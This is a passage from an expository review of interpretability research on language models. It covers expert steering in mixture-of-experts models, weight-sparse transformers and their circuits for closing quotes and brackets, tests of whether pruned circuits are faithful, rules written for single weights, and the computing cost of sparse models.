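where d · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden vector, s is a fixed nonlinear function and u is the direction in which the expert changes the vector. An expert is therefore equivalent to a single neuron. The model has 1,024 of them in each of its eight layers and uses 12 for each token.

To find out what an expert does, Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the ten words that its output direction promotes most. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes the names of European capitals. Only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists, and 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic, which contradicts the paper's description of the experts as having a single meaning "by construction". The design limits each expert to one direction, but a direction can still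 combine several concepts.

The labels did predict the effects of some interventions. When Ternovtsii and Bilak moved tokens' positions towards the centroid of an expert labelled for time, the probability of time words rose by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". Blocking one geographic expert reduced the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent, while blocking a random expert had no effect. This is a weak control because about 99 per cent of the experts are idle for any given token. Blocking another active expert would have been a better one. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

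A version with an ordinary router responded to similar steering and predicted text slightly better, so experts can be controlled without geometric routing. The advantage of geometric routing is that it provides the map of centroids without further tests. The models had at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles, so the map might be harder to read in a larger model.

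Even a clear map would explain only part of why a token goes to a particular expert. Each expert's label comes from the words it promotes, not from its centroid, and the model still computes a token's position from the whole hidden vector. An inspector can see that a token is near the expert labelled "time", but not which earlier words put it there.

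## Weight-sparse transformers: larger models whose units read fewer inputs

Each expert in an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer reads the whole hidden vector. In a weight-sparse transformer, a variant of the standard design for language models, most weights are zero. A unit ignores any input whose weight is zero, so each unit reads from and writes to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes such models trained at OpenAI. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

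### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They learned to predict Python code that larger OpenAI models had written.

After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the software updates every weight before choosing which to keep. A milder limit allows only about a quarter of the units at each point in the network to be active for a given token.

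### Isolating the part that performs a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and a third is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit:

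1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the hidden vector.
2. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input.
3. Software adjusts the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on.
4. It then looks for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target error, usually equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

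The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

### From an opening quote to a closing quote

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its input is code such as print("hello, in which the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the computation in four steps:

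1. The opening token activates one channel if the quotation mark is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read these channels. The first produces a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark. The second produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening token and copies its quote type to the last token.
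4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

In the third step, every token has a key and a value, and the last token has a query. The head multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Here the query is nearly constant, the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type. Suppose the product is 8 for the opening quote and 0 for each of nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets 99.7 per cent of the weight, e⁸/(e⁸ + 9), so the head copies its type almost unchanged.

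The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace a circuit this small without knowing the task in advance. They are less optimistic about the bracket-counting circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

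The bracket circuit nevertheless led to a correct prediction. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. Two among 60 tokens give only 0.033, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than the circuit's own score because it comes from testing the whole model on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

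### Comparing circuits at equal loss

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task error.

The researchers also checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it performs the task while every other node stays fixed at its average value. Pruning selects circuits for this ability, so passing the test is weak evidence. To test necessity, they fixed only the circuit's nodes, and the model performed much worse on the tasks.

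Counting edges favours the sparse model, however, because a circuit from a model with fewer connections will usually have fewer edges than another circuit with the same number of nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it a little more. The circuits for recognising particular classes had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively, but slightly more nodes. Deleting connections after training therefore did not make that model's decisions simpler. Gao and colleagues limited connections much more severely and throughout most of training, so their circuits may have fewer nodes as well.

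### Adding units without adding connections

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues widened the hidden vector without changing the number of layers or nonzero weights. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for one weight matrix.

| Channels | Neurons | Possible connections | Nonzero connections | Connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 million | 80,000 | 20 |
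| 2,000 | 8,000 | 16 million | 80,000 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 64 million | 80,000 | 5 |

The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller, but it made the predictions worse.

If size means the total number of weights, including zeros, this result is evidence against the hypothesis that larger models are harder to inspect. If we count only nonzero weights, because zeros don't affect the output, the model's size stayed the same and cannot explain why the circuits shrank. They more likely shrank because the same number of connections was spread over more units. This is a cleaner test of the hypothesis than Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5.

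The experiment measured only small circuits for simple tasks. Labeling every unit would take more work in the wider model. Gao and colleagues also tested whether a circuit still worked if each node could take only two values, since on-off signals are easier to explain. This measure gave a different result, though a noisy one. Circuits from wider models generally passed more easily, but so did circuits from models with more nonzero weights.

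*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) held size constant in a different way. It compared two five-layer models trained on children's stories, each with 8,192 neurons per layer. In one, only the eight most active neurons in each layer could respond to a token. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate that neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time for the restricted model and 67 per cent for the unrestricted one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Size cannot explain the gap, because the two models have the same number of parameters.

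Each neuron in the restricted model can still read all 256 channels of the hidden vector, so limiting how many inputs a unit reads is not the only way to make it easier to describe.

### Does the circuit show what the model does?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories, and measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

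Drori then found several signs that the circuits did not match the models' real computations:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
- In one circuit for choosing pronouns, an attention head gave every token equal weight. In the complete model, the same head focused on the name.
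- One node identified questions in the pruned model but not in the complete one.

A fourth test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by using the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right in 81 per cent of same-gender cases, so it must usually have relied on something like the first method. Yet pruning often found a circuit that used only the second method.

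Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, a change that may have caused part of the problem. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also say their checks fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

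### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task or isolating a circuit. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model matters at the words "import" and "from".

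To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text. The table shows how many nonzero feed-forward weights had a rule that worked reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
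|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | None | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so the gap between them is the best evidence in the table that sparsity helps. Most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule, although some may follow patterns too complex for a short rule about nearby tokens. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

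### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. The researchers doubt that these models will ever be as efficient as dense ones, so they do not expect to build a leading model this way.

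They also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this as an unsolved problem. Even in the small models, some nodes are polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a weight-sparse version of the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, with 26.8 million nonzero weights in its layers. On two of four tasks, disabling the circuit they found barely affected performance or improved it, so the model did not depend on that circuit. However, only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, so this is a much weaker test of sparsity than OpenAI's models provide.

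Using sparse models to explain existing dense ones would take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their hidden vectors at each step. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary.

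Yan and colleagues instead convert a trained model directly. They replace a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, which creates intermediate units that each read and write only a few channels. After they converted all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights, the converted model predicted text as well as their sparse model trained from scratch, and the conversion used less than 1 per cent as much text. They also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix.

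### Separation that nobody assigned

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designs with explicit modules from designs in which sparsity encourages separate parts to form during training. Feature routing belongs with the explicit designs. For example, the designers of the pneumonia model gave age its own curve. In OpenAI's model, the use of two neurons to handle quotation marks emerged during training under the limit on connections, and the researchers had to search for it.

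Limiting each unit's connections also doesn't limit the interaction order. If every unit reads four others, a unit three layers up can depend on 64 inputs. Similarly, each exclusive-or step in the chain for 20-feature parity reads only two values, but the final result depends on all 20 features. An inspector can follow each step of a sparse circuit, but cannot assume that the effect of one input is independent of the others.

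Another difference is that attention selects which token supplies the value for each text. In the quote circuit, it works much like InterpretCC's gate, except that an inspector can trace the selection back through one channel to a neuron that detects quotation marks.
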